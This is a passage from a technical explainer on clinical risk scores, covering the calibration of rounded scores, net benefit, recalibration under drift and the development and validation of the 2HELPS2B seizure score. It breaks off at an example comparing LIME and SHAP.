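Multiplying everyone's total by three leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUC does not change. The predicted risks do change, because each total moves further from zero and the logistic function then gives a risk further from 50%. A total of 0.8 gives a risk of 69%, but a total of 2.4 gives 92%. Similarly, a risk of 31% falls to 8%. If the original model was well calibrated, the new one has a calibration slope of one third. Rounding afterwards may change the order of some patients, but this usually does much less harm than the change of scale.

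Unit weighting has a similar effect because it enlarges small coefficients. A coefficient of 0.15 multiplies the odds of the event by 1.16, but once rounded up to one point, it multiplies them by 2.7. The AUC barely reflects this change. On the rearrest data, unit weighting had an AUC of 0.698, almost the same as RiskSLIM's 0.699, but its CAL was 21.8%, nine times RiskSLIM's.

CAL can also understate the damage from rounding. In the telemarketing data, rescaled rounding had an AUC of 0.700 and a CAL of 11.2%, less than half its CAL of 24.2% on the rearrest data. But only 11.3% of people opened an account, so a model that gave everyone a risk near zero would have about the same CAL. The final score from rescaled rounding had a logistic loss of 11.9, compared with 0.289 for RiskSLIM. A loss of 11.9 is equivalent to giving every actual outcome a probability of about 1 in 150,000.

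The comparison puts rescaling at a disadvantage because Ustun and Rudin enter the enlarged totals directly into the logistic function. Dividing each total by the scaling constant first would correct most of the resulting miscalibration. Another option is to ignore the logistic function and fill in the risk table with observed rates, as Gage and colleagues did for CHADS2. Ustun and Rudin acknowledge that their versions of the traditional methods leave out the human judgement that goes into real scores.

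### What Platt scaling can and cannot repair

Platt scaling is a common way to correct a model's probabilities after training. It fits a small logistic regression with the total score s as its only input:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b·s)))

In Platt scaling, changing a raises or lowers all the risks, and changing b spreads them out or draws them together. If rescaling tripled the totals, setting b to about one third would restore the original scale. Ustun and Rudin found that Platt scaling improved the calibration of scores made by rounding and rescaled rounding.

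Platt scaling cannot separate patients who have the same total score. When rounding removes an item, patients with and without that finding may get the same score, and any formula based on the score then gives them the same risk. The rounded income score, for example, had only two items, and all its predicted risks lay between 20% and 60%. Platt scaling can change those few risk values but cannot increase the number of distinct values.

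Platt scaling also cannot correct scores that are in the wrong order or improve a low AUC, because it preserves the order of the scores as long as b is positive. If patients with three points have the event less often than patients with two, it will still give the patients with three points the higher risk. The rescaled rearrest score had reversals of this kind. Printing the observed rate for each score would correct the percentages, but an extra point would then sometimes lower the stated risk.

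### Judging a score by the decisions it leads to

A clinic that treats everyone with a risk above 10% does not care much whether a patient's risk is 80% or 90%. CAL and the logistic loss count errors there too. Net benefit instead measures how useful a score is at the cut-off where the clinic acts:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) · t/(1 − t)

Here t is the cut-off and N is the number of patients. TP (true positives) is the number of flagged patients who would have the event, and FP (false positives) is the number who would not. A doctor willing to treat at a risk of 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive subtracts one ninth of a true positive.

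Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients will have the event, and the clinic uses a cut-off of 10%:

| Strategy | Treated | Of these, with event | Without event | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | 150 | 850 | 0.056 |
| Use a well-calibrated score | 400 | 125 | 275 | 0.094 |
| Use the same score with every risk doubled | 700 | 145 | 555 | 0.083 |

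Among 1,000 patients, a net benefit of 0.094 is worth as much as treating 94 who need it and nobody who does not. Doubling the predicted risks brings another 300 patients above the cut-off, only 20 of whom will have the event. This lowers the net benefit to 0.083 but leaves the AUC unchanged.

Different doctors may prefer different cut-offs, so researchers often plot net benefit over a range of them, in a graph called a decision curve. At any cut-off, a score with moderate calibration does at least as well as treating everyone or treating nobody. Each group it flags has a risk above the cut-off, so treating that group does more good than harm by the doctor's standard. However, a calibrated score may do no better than those two strategies, as with the telemarketing model that gives everyone the same risk.

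### Training a score on net benefit

Wenhao Chi and Ş. İlker Birbil argue in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* that a score should be trained for the decisions it will support. Their method chooses the points together with a separate minimum total for each risk cut-off. For example, it might flag patients with at least 10 points at the 10% cut-off and at least 15 at the 20% cut-off. It maximises the weighted sum of the net benefits at all the cut-offs, minus a small penalty for each item in the score.

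The minimum totals divide the patients into bands. If the observed rate in a band falls outside the band's range, a relabelling step moves its patients into the neighbouring band. The step then assigns everyone in a band that band's observed rate as their predicted risk, so the calibration error on the training data is zero by construction.

One of their scores uses records of 150,000 borrowers to predict a serious late payment within two years:

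| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Any earlier late payment | 9 |
| Share of available credit in use, from 0 to 1.5 | 10 × the share |
| Eight or more open loans and credit lines | 1 |
| At least one property loan | −1 |
| Age 52 or over | −2 |

The predicted risk is 2.8% for up to 9 points, 14.0% for 10 to 14 points, 26.8% for 15 to 17 points and 90.0% at 25 points. A 40-year-old borrower with an earlier late payment and 30% of their credit in use has 12 points if no other items apply. Their predicted risk is therefore 14.0%, and a lender with a 10% cut-off would flag them.

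The bands suit that decision but give little information about the people within them. A borrower with 9 points because of an earlier late payment gets the same stated risk of 2.8% as an older homeowner with −3 points, though their true risks probably differ. The lender would also need a new model if it wanted a cut-off of 5%.

Chi and Birbil compared their method with RiskSLIM on eight public datasets, using ten cut-offs from 0% to 90%. On test data, their method's average net benefit was higher than RiskSLIM's on four datasets, lower on three and equal on the mushroom data. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.997). RiskSLIM reached its ten-minute limit without proving optimality on six datasets, so it might have done better with more time.

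Their scores were better calibrated than RiskSLIM's on five datasets and worse on one, but the relabelling step explains this advantage. Without it, their scores had a higher calibration error than RiskSLIM's on all eight datasets, including 7.9% against 3.9% on the spam data. When they applied the same step to RiskSLIM, its error fell on six datasets. With relabelling, the errors on the spam data were 1.1% for their method and 1.4% for RiskSLIM.

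On a test set of borrowers, the new method had a net benefit of 0.0115, RiskSLIM 0.0099 and ordinary logistic regression 0.0116. Logistic regression minimises the same loss as RiskSLIM, so RiskSLIM's lower figure probably comes from its whole-number points or the time limit, not from the loss.

Restricting points to whole numbers can matter a lot. On data from 306 patients who had surgery for breast cancer, the provably best RiskSLIM score had no items, although logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.684 on the same data. The likely reason is that the three variables were continuous. One point per year of age, for example, would multiply the odds by 2.7 with each year, which is far too much, and the only smaller whole number is zero.

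So far, there is little evidence that training on net benefit leads to better decisions than training on the logistic loss. Net benefit is still useful for testing a finished score at the cut-offs a clinic will use.

### How calibration decays

A score that is well calibrated in one hospital may not be in another. Van Calster and colleagues list several causes, including differences in disease prevalence, patient referral, treatment and laboratory methods. These differences often affect how well the score ranks patients less than they affect the accuracy of its predicted risks.

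*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports an extreme case of miscalibration, in a model for thyroid cancer that stops responding to radioactive iodine. When researchers tested the model on patients from another place, its AUC was still close to 0.90, but only 61% as many patients had the event as it predicted, and the calibration slope was 0.304.

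Models can also underestimate risk. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model for patients who have had surgery to repair the aorta, the body's main artery. In the original hospital, its calibration intercept was 0.005 and its slope 1.007, both almost perfect. In a second hospital, the slope was still acceptable at 0.859, but the intercept was 1.633, so the true odds of a long stay were about five times the predicted odds. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% had a true risk of roughly 56%. The researchers suggest differences in care, discharge policies or referrals as possible reasons.

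The direction of the error is hard to predict. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for narrowed coronary arteries built on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the condition. The model overestimated risk at a hospital in Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04, even though the condition was more common there (44% of 4,888 patients), which might lead one to expect underestimates. Its predictions were also too extreme, with a slope of 0.63.

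Calibration also changes over time within one place, usually more gently. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) finds that, in British data, a cardiovascular model begins to overestimate risk at later dates, though not by much. This is in line with a long-term fall in heart disease.

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examines a Polish registry of intensive care patients from 2010 to 2020. It distinguishes level drift, in which everyone's risk shifts but the items keep their relative importance, from structural drift, in which the correct coefficients change. Of 37 adjusted associations between a patient characteristic and death, 15 differed significantly between earlier and later years. A model built on earlier patients still ranked later patients by risk as well as it had ranked earlier ones, and its calibration slope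 was near 1, but it overestimated the number of deaths towards the end of the period. The changes in individual associations had partly cancelled out, leaving mainly level drift.

### Recalibrating a point score

Level drift is easy to correct in a point score, because the points can stay as they are. The hospital adjusts the intercept until the average predicted risk matches its own event rate, then prints a new risk table. Suppose a score has an intercept of −3 and the true odds at this hospital are half the predicted odds. Subtracting 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) from the intercept corrects every row:

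| Points | Original risk | Recalibrated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 73.1% | 57.6% |

The new intercept does not have to be a whole number, since users see only the table. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* changes only the intercept of a model that predicts serious coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. This was reasonable because these aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of patients in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou.

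If the risks are also too extreme or too modest, the hospital can use Platt scaling, which requires estimating one more number and again changes only the table. Replacing the risk in each row with the locally observed rate is more flexible but requires many patients at every score, as the wide confidence interval for the highest CHADS2 score shows.

Correcting structural drift requires new points, so the model must be fitted again. Refitting improved calibration for the coronary model in Innsbruck, but that hospital had almost 5,000 patients. With less local data, a new model may be no more reliable than a corrected old one. In *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, models built only on local patients had acceptable calibration slopes in all settings but one, though with wide confidence intervals.

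Hospitals can monitor a score to find out when it needs correcting. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a system that updates a calibration curve as outcomes come in, raises an alarm when the error exceeds a limit, and identifies recent, stable data for recalibration. (How well a RiskSLIM score for seizures kept its calibration in new patients belongs to the next section.)

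However, successful treatment can look like drift. If doctors give anticoagulants to everyone with a high stroke score, fewer of those patients will have strokes, and the score will seem to overestimate their risk. A hospital that recalibrated the score on these patients would lower the predicted risks, and doctors might then stop giving the treatment that had prevented the strokes.

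## Sparsity: what each variable buys in a score for seizure risk

Adding an item can improve a score's predictions, but someone then has to collect it for every patient. Ustun, Rudin and a group of neurologists weighed this trade-off on the seizure problem that LCPA solved within 20 minutes, by building scores of several sizes from the same records. Hospitals have since used one of these scores.

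An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Many seizures in critically ill patients cause no visible movement, so doctors can detect them only by EEG, often by recording continuously for a day or more. Such long recordings tie up machines and specialist staff, so hospitals want to know which patients can safely stop monitoring early.

Ustun and Rudin had 5,427 recordings, which came from 4,772 patients according to Medical Xpress' *2HELPS2B model identifies seizure risk in critically ill* (2017). The seizure rate was 12.5%. The 87 candidate inputs covered medical history, diagnoses and five standard EEG patterns. About half of these inputs described how fast a pattern repeats, either as a number or by whether it passed one of several cut-offs.

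### The six items of 2HELPS2B

Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, wrote that doctors had no validated way to combine the known risk factors. They used RiskSLIM to build a score called 2HELPS2B, after its items. They limited the score to at most six items and did not allow points that contradicted medical knowledge.

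| Part of the name | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | Any rhythmic or repeating pattern faster than 2 hertz (twice a second) | 1 |
| E | Isolated spikes or sharp waves (sporadic epileptiform discharges) | 1 |
| L | Repeating discharges or slow rhythmic waves on one side of the brain, or independent repeating discharges on both sides | 1 |
| P | Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern ("plus" features) | 1 |
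| S | A known or suspected seizure before the recording | 1 |
| 2B | Brief potentially ictal rhythmic discharges (BIRDs), which are bursts of fast rhythmic waves lasting less than ten seconds | 2 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

Suppose a nurse sees a patient's right arm twitch rhythmically after a brain haemorrhage. The EEG shows discharges repeating about once a second on the left side of the brain. The suspected seizure and the discharges add one point each. The intercept is −3, so s = −3 + 2 = −1 and the risk is 26.9%. If the discharges also had sharp activity on top of them, the patient would have three points and a risk of 50%.

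BIRDs appeared in only 3.2% of the patients in the development data, but 69% of those patients had seizures, according to the review *BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring*. BIRDs add two points to the score, which multiplies the predicted odds of a seizure by 7.4.

### From 29 coefficients to four

After 2017 the neurologists asked for a quicker score with at most four items, because some items in 2HELPS2B can require a reader to check many patterns. They also added 24 rules about which items could appear together. For example, a score could refer to the frequency of one specific pattern or of any pattern, but not both, and it could use at most two frequency cut-offs per pattern.

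Ustun and Rudin report these results from five-fold cross-validation. Size here means the number of non-zero coefficients, leaving out the intercept.

| Model | Size | AUC | CAL | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29 | 0.844 | 2.6% | None |
| Logistic regression | 26 | 0.845 | 2.7% | No coefficients that contradict medical knowledge |
| 2HELPS2B | 6 | 0.819 | 2.7% | The same, plus whole-number points and at most six items |
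| RiskSLIM | 5 | 0.816 | 3.4% | At most five items, presumably with the 24 rules |
| RiskSLIM | 4 | 0.801 | 2.5% | At most four items, with the 24 rules |

Out of 1,000 pairs of patients, one with a seizure and one without, the largest model ranks about 844 correctly, 2HELPS2B 819 and the four-item score 801. Cutting the model from 29 coefficients to six loses about one correctly ranked pair per coefficient removed, while cutting it from five to four loses 15. Most of the 87 inputs add very little once a model includes the best few.

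Although the restrictions differ from row to row, the limit on size is essentially all that separates 2HELPS2B from the four-item score. The ban on medically implausible coefficients did not reduce performance, and none of the six items in 2HELPS2B breaks any of the 24 rules. The AUC of the four-item score ranged from 0.758 to 0.841 across the five test groups, so a gap of 0.015 between small scores could be partly due to chance.

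CAL hardly changes with model size. It is a poor measure of an item's value because a model with no items can have a very low CAL, as in the telemarketing data.

The logistic loss is more informative. Predicting the average risk for everyone gives a loss of 0.377 on these data. The 29-coefficient regression reduces the training loss to 0.272, and the four-item score achieves 80% of that reduction, with a loss of 0.293.

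### Why the fifth item was not worth the time

The five-item score included an item for whether any pattern was faster than about 2 hertz. To rule this out, the reader may have to find every rhythmic or repeating pattern in the recording and estimate its speed. The team preferred the four-item score because, in their view, a gain of 0.015 in AUC did not justify the extra work.

Later data support that choice. Moffet, Subramaniam and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients*, counted the findings in 1,528 patients who had head injuries or bleeding in or around the brain but no history of epilepsy. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the AUC for each finding used alone, with ties counted as half.

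| Finding | Patients with it | Of these, with seizures | AUC alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating discharges on one side | 19.5% | 44.6% | 0.75 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 25.6% | 28.1% | 0.65 |
| Plus features | 10.5% | 36.0% | 0.60 |
| BIRDs | 9.1% | 36.0% | 0.58 |
| Seizure just before the EEG | 9.3% | 23.2% | 0.54 |
| Pattern faster than 2 hertz | 1.4% | 27.3% | 0.51 |

The whole score had an AUC of 0.81 in these patients, and repeating discharges alone reached 0.75. The speed item is close to useless for ranking because only 22 of the 1,528 patients had a pattern that fast. Measuring the speed did not change the scores of the other 1,506.

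An item's points depend on how much the finding raises the odds of a seizure for a patient who has it, whereas its effect on the AUC also depends on how many patients have it. BIRDs get the most points in 2HELPS2B but add little to the AUC because they are uncommon. A team that judged items only by their effect on the AUC might drop BIRDs and then badly underestimate the risk for the few patients who have them.

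The number of items is also an imperfect measure of effort. The "L" item in 2HELPS2B counts as one, but a reader may have to look for three patterns before ruling it out. The four-item score requires the reader to look for three patterns in total: repeating discharges on one side, BIRDs, and isolated spikes or sharp waves. A patient has at least two points if and only if one or more of these is present, so staff can remember that cut-off as a rule in words. Ustun and Rudin suggest a more direct solution, which is to give each item its own penalty, as SLIM can, based on how long the item takes to evaluate.

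The six-item score is the one that later studies tested and hospitals adopted, so its users still have to check the speed of the patterns.

### How a weak method makes a rule look expensive

Ustun and Rudin also tried to meet the four-item limit and the other rules by rounding logistic regressions. They again converted regressions with 1,100 different settings into scores, but this time threw out every score that broke a rule before choosing the best.

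| Method | AUC | CAL | Items | Settings that met every rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskSLIM | 0.801 | 2.5% | 4 | 100% |
| Pooled rounding | 0.740 | 5.3% | 2 | 20% |
| Pooled rounding, polished | 0.745 | 3.0% | 2 | 20% |
| Pooled rescaled rounding | 0.736 | 12.2% | 3 | 2% |
| Pooled rescaled rounding, polished | 0.731 | 6.2% | 3 | 5% |
| Pooled sequential rounding | 0.738 | 4.2% | 3 | 4% |
| Pooled sequential rounding, polished | 0.745 | 2.8% | 3 | 4% |

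The best rounding methods reached an AUC of 0.745 (the paper's text gives 0.754, probably a swap of two digits). None of the three traditional methods could produce a score that met all the rules. Even when the team enforced only the size limit and the ban on implausible points, the best traditional method reached an AUC of just 0.761.

Choosing among 1,100 settings and testing the choice fairly requires a second cross-validation inside each training set, which comes to 1,100 × 5 × (5 + 1) = 33,000 models for each method. RiskSLIM needed six models, one for each of the five test groups and a final one on all the data. These counts exaggerate the difference in computing time, because a logistic regression is much quicker to fit than an integer program.

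A hospital that had only the rounding methods would overestimate how much its rules reduce AUC. With those methods, AUC falls from 0.844 without the rules to 0.745 with them, a loss of 0.099. The four-item RiskSLIM score shows that the rules account for at most 0.043 of this. The rounding methods caused the rest, which is more than half of the loss, so relaxing the four-item limit would be the wrong way to recover it.

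Switching to decimal coefficients would not have revealed the mistake. A regression with at most four decimal coefficients reached only 0.742, even though it was allowed to break the 24 rules. Ustun and Rudin print a similar model:

s = −2.35 + 0.91 × (any pattern from the "L" item) + 0.03 × (prior seizure) + 0.61 × (speed of the one-sided discharges in hertz)

The coefficient for a prior seizure is so small that it would round to zero. A likely reason is the shrinkage that weakens short lasso models.

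The four-item score has a certificate of optimality, and its AUC was almost the same in training (0.806) as in cross-validation. A four-item score with a much higher AUC is therefore unlikely to exist among these inputs. The comparison is less informative about quick methods in general, because all the rounding methods started from penalised regressions. Ustun and Rudin did not include a direct search such as the one FasterRisk later used, which might have come much closer to 0.801.

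Some of the rounded scores had a further problem that the averages hide. In one of them, patients with 3.5 points had more seizures than patients with 4. The neurologists warned that this would undermine doctors' trust in the score. (The section on whether deep networks predict better covers neural networks tested on the same seizure data.)

### The score on new patients

In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk Prediction*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) tested the finished six-item score on 2,111 adults at five American hospital centres and one in Brussels. All had continuous EEG for at least 12 hours between 2012 and 2019. The team excluded patients whose EEG was meant to predict recovery after cardiac arrest.

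| Points | Predicted risk | Observed, 2017 data | Observed, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The AUC was 0.804, compared with 0.819 in the original data. Aaron Struck, the neurologist who led both studies, told The Hospitalist in 2018 that the calibration error was more relevant than the AUC, so the 2020 study defined success as a calibration error below 5%. The error was 4.0%, with a confidence interval of 2.8% to 6.2%, so the true error could exceed the limit. This calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and observed risk, which gives large gaps more weight than the CAL used elsewhere.

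The match is impressive because seizures were much more common among the new patients, at 22.3% compared with 12.5%. The seizure rate at each score barely changed, which suggests that the new group included more patients with high scores. The score slightly underestimated the risk for patients with one or more points. Its largest error, at two points, was already present in 2017. RiskSLIM could not have assigned a risk of 34%, which lies between two of its possible values, but a hospital can correct the printed table.

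To repeat the 2017 method, the team calculated each score in this first test from the whole recording, including anything that appeared after a seizure had begun. High scores could therefore be associated with seizures even if the warning signs came too late to be useful.

The team therefore ran a second test that used only the first hour of each recording and left out patients who had a seizure during that hour. The calibration error was 4.2%. Patients with no points had a 3.1% risk of a later seizure, those with one point 12.0%, and those with two or more 26.6%. The first two figures agree with the risk table. The third is lower than expected, because the table gives a risk of 27% for exactly two points and higher risks for more points. For early decisions, the table seems to overstate the highest risks somewhat.

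### How long to keep recording

The first-hour score also helps determine how long to monitor a patient. For 1,407 patients at two of the hospitals, the team had the exact minute at which any first seizure began. Of these patients, 154 had a seizure in the first hour and needed longer monitoring anyway. For the rest, the team calculated how quickly the remaining risk of a seizure within 72 hours fell as the recording continued without one.

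| Points in first hour | Recommended recording | Risk of missing a seizure | Recording needed for a risk under 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 3.1% | 3.3 hours |
| 1 | 12 hours | 4.0% | 29 hours |
| 2 or more | At least 24 hours | 3.1% | 30.3 hours |

The patient with the haemorrhage, the twitching arm and the one-sided discharges has two points and needs at least a day of EEG. The patient would have one point with the same discharges but no suspected seizure, and would need 12 hours of EEG unless new findings raised the score during that time.

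The third column, which Struck and colleagues call a false negative rate, is a share of all patients in the row, not just of those with seizures. Among the 594 patients with no points, a risk of 3.1% means that about 18 would have seizures that were missed if the recording stopped after an hour. Whether that is acceptable is a judgement about risk and resources. Lowering the limit on acceptable risk from 5% to 2% more than doubles the recommended recording time for patients with one point.

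The recommendation for two or more points is the least certain. The confidence interval for the 3.1% runs from 0.3% to 8.6%, and many of these patients have patterns that require treatment and observation whether or not a seizure follows. The data also stop at 72 hours, so patients who remain confused for longer may need another EEG.

### Patients with brain injuries

In the acute brain injury study, Moffet and colleagues compared the six items of 2HELPS2B with a larger regression that could use 18 EEG findings as well as age, type of injury, level of consciousness and recent seizures. The regression had an AUC of 0.84 and 2HELPS2B had 0.81, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was close to the difference between the models with 29 and six coefficients in the original data. However, the test set included only half of the 1,528 patients, so the study could easily have missed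 a real difference of this size.

Clinical facts without EEG findings reached only 0.65. Most of the useful information about seizure risk is therefore in the EEG recording, and a score built from the medical record alone would be easier to fill in but much less accurate.

The same number of points meant different risks in different injuries:

| Points | Bleeding from an aneurysm | Bleeding within the brain | Blood beneath the brain's outer covering | Head injury |
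|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 17.6% | 15.7% | 8.3% |
| 2 or more | 17.6% | 38.5% | 48.5% | 30.8% |

A score of zero is reassuring in all four groups. At higher scores, injury type seems to matter, but the last row combines patients with two points and patients with five or more, and the head injury figures come from only 163 patients. Adding an item for injury type might make the predicted risks more accurate for some of these patients, even if it hardly changed the overall AUC.

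This study is not a fully external test, because its patients came from the same database that the developers had used and the team again scored whole recordings. Moffet and colleagues say the database came from three hospitals, while Ustun and Rudin describe recordings from 41 hospitals. If three is correct, the original data were less varied than Ustun and Rudin's description suggests.

### What happened when hospitals used it

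In January 2025, the University of Texas Medical Branch added the score and the recommended recording time to its EEG reports. Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues hoped to cut monitoring by 30% in patients with at most two points, and they report a cut of 22.5% in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (2025).

That figure matches the difference between December, the highest month at 28 hours, and February, the lowest at 21.7. The average across all patients fell from 27.0 hours in the two months before the change to 22.6 hours in the four months after it, a reduction of about 16%. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could account for some of the reduction.

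| Points | Hours before | Hours after | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 27.6 | 22.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 24 |

Doctors shortened the recordings but still made them much longer than recommended, particularly for patients with no points, though there were only 14 such patients before the change and 16 after it. The team noticed that many of the longest recordings were of patients who had survived a cardiac arrest. Doctors may have ordered these EEGs to predict recovery, and a seizure score can't be used to decide when to stop an EEG ordered for another reason.

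None of the 101 patients with up to two points had a seizure during monitoring, although the risk table predicts about 17 seizures in a group with their scores. The hospitals' patients came largely from general wards and may have been at lower risk than the patients in the original data. If so, the table needs recalibrating for these hospitals. The team also called two points "low risk", whereas the 2020 validation put patients with two points in its highest-risk group. A hospital that shortened monitoring for these patients because of the "low risk" label would be going against the evidence for the score.

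### Shorter and simpler recordings

Many hospitals have no continuous EEG. Rapid EEG systems use a headband of electrodes that staff without EEG training can put on within minutes. The review *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care* summarises a 2024 study by Kalkach-Aparicio and others of 240 patients recorded this way. The score's AUC was 0.85 with the headband and 0.89 in a matched group with conventional EEG, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among patients with no points, 2.1% of the headband group and 1.6% of the conventional EEG group went on to have seizures.

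These results make the score useful in more places, such as emergency departments. *From prehospital care to the emergency department* (2026) suggests using it there to decide whose recording an expert should read first. But the neurologist David Chuang writes that the headband may not fit over a surgical wound or skull injury, and that the disposable device is expensive.

Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied the score to 670 ordinary EEGs in Taiwan, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long. They left out 26 recordings that already showed a seizure, and on the rest the score predicted seizures in the next 24 hours with an AUC of 0.881. No patient with zero points had a seizure in that time, and 12% of those with one point did, as the risk table predicts.

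Much of the high AUC comes from one item, an earlier seizure. Of the 86 recordings followed by a seizure within a day, 79 came from patients who had already had one. Based on the study's counts, that item alone would have an AUC of about 0.77. In the brain injury study, a recent seizure alone had an AUC of only 0.54. An item's value depends on who the patients are, and many of those in Taiwan had been sent for an EEG because of a seizure.

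The study also counted mainly convulsions that staff could see. The hospital had no continuous EEG, so silent seizures, the kind the score was built to find, could go unnoticed. Among the 246 recordings made because of unexplained changes in consciousness, only four were followed by a recorded seizure within a day, too few to show whether a short EEG can safely rule out seizures in these patients.

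### Expert readers and patient outcomes

Deciding which points apply takes training, even though adding them up takes seconds, because a reader has to tell BIRDs from harmless rhythms and recognise a plus feature on top of a repeating discharge. Struck and colleagues advise users to learn the standard terminology first, and they cite evidence that trained readers agree well on it. In the Taiwanese study, a general neurologist first reported each EEG, and an epilepsy specialist later reread them all for the research. Hsiao and colleagues did not compare the two readings, so their results do not show how well the score works with the reports that doctors had at the time. Cutting the score from six items to four reduces the number of such judgements, but an expert still has to make the rest.

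In a small study from Ecuador, *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, Roosemberg, Bolaños and colleagues (2026) followed 33 patients who had remained unresponsive for at least three days after doctors stopped sedation. Four of the nine patients who scored two or more points showed no improvement, compared with one of the 24 who scored lower. Five patients in each group died, and the difference in death rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.090). The team did not adjust for how ill the patients were at the start and concluded that the score has no proven value of its own for predicting recovery.

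A score that predicts bad outcomes may not help prevent them, and none of these studies compared survival or disability between patients whose doctors used the score and similar patients whose doctors did not. The Texas team measured hours of recording, and the 2020 validation lists cost-effectiveness, seizure detection across a whole hospital and patient outcomes as subjects for future research. For the score to improve outcomes, treating the extra seizures found would also have to help patients recover. As evidence that it does, Struck and colleagues cite studies in which patients with seizures fared worse, but this could be partly because those patients had more severe brain injuries.

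## Interpretable by design or explained afterwards

A neurologist can check a 2HELPS2B score by hand using an EEG report. Nobody could check a neural network's estimate of seizure risk this way, so developers often add a second program that lists the findings behind each prediction. Researchers disagree about whether such a list can adequately replace a calculation that people can read.

A model is interpretable by design, or ante-hoc, if the formula people read is the one that produces every prediction. A post-hoc explanation is a separate account, produced after training, of a black box that still makes the predictions. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure, in which a second algorithm fits a simple model to the black box's predictions rather than to patient outcomes. The simple model's fidelity is how closely it matches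 the black box. If the black box wrongly gives a dying patient a 5% risk of death, a simple model with perfect fidelity also gives 5%.

This distinction follows Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Marcinkevičs and Vogt adopt Rudin's terms in *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), but note that many researchers treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms.

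### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretable" has several meanings. It can mean that a person can follow a model's whole calculation, which Lipton calls simulatability, or understand each of its parts, which he calls decomposability. People also hope to learn from a model why the world behaves as it does, but a model trained only to predict need not reflect causes.

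The FasterRisk score for heart-pump patients shows the difference. Take a 60-year-old who is on an external heart-lung machine before the operation and has none of the other findings:

| Meaning | Does the score provide it? |
|---|---|
| Following the whole calculation | Yes. Two points for age and two for the machine make four, which gives a 13.8% risk of death within 90 days. |
| Understanding each part | Yes. With the other items unchanged, being on the machine multiplies the odds of death by about 2.1. |
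| Knowing why the world behaves so | No. The score does not show what would happen if doctors removed the machine. |

Without the machine, the patient's score would fall to two points and the predicted risk to 7.2%, but disconnecting the patient could be fatal. Doctors use the machine for people whose hearts are already failing badly, so the two points it adds to the score mostly reflect how ill those people are.

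Lipton also discusses algorithmic transparency, which means understanding how the training method behaves. RiskSLIM provides an unusually strong form of this when it certifies a score as optimal. FasterRisk's scores are just as easy to read but have no proof of optimality. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

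No type of model has these properties automatically. Lipton argues that a linear model with very many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A risk score is readable because it is short and its items have plain meanings, so a score that is long or has obscure items is harder to defend.

### How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) are widely used post-hoc methods that can explain any black-box model's prediction for an individual patient.

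LIME builds a small linear model around the patient:

1. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record, for example with a finding removed.
2. It runs the black box on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the patient.
4. It fits a short linear model to the black box's predictions and presents the coefficients as the explanation.

SHAP takes the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction for all patients, and divides it among the patient's findings. It adds the findings one at a time and records how much each changes the expected prediction. The change depends on which findings have already been added, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. With 50 findings there are about a million billion sets of findings that could already have been added, so practical versions usually rely on sampling or shortcuts for particular types of model.

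An invented black box shows how the two can disagree. It predicts a 50% risk of death for patients who are over 60 and have low blood pressure, and 10% for everyone else. In this hospital 90% of patients are over 60 and 10% have low blood pressure, and the two findings are unrelated. The average prediction is therefore 13.6%. For a patient with both findings, the methods give these contributions in percentage points:

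| Method | Over 60 | Low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 2.2 | 34.2 |
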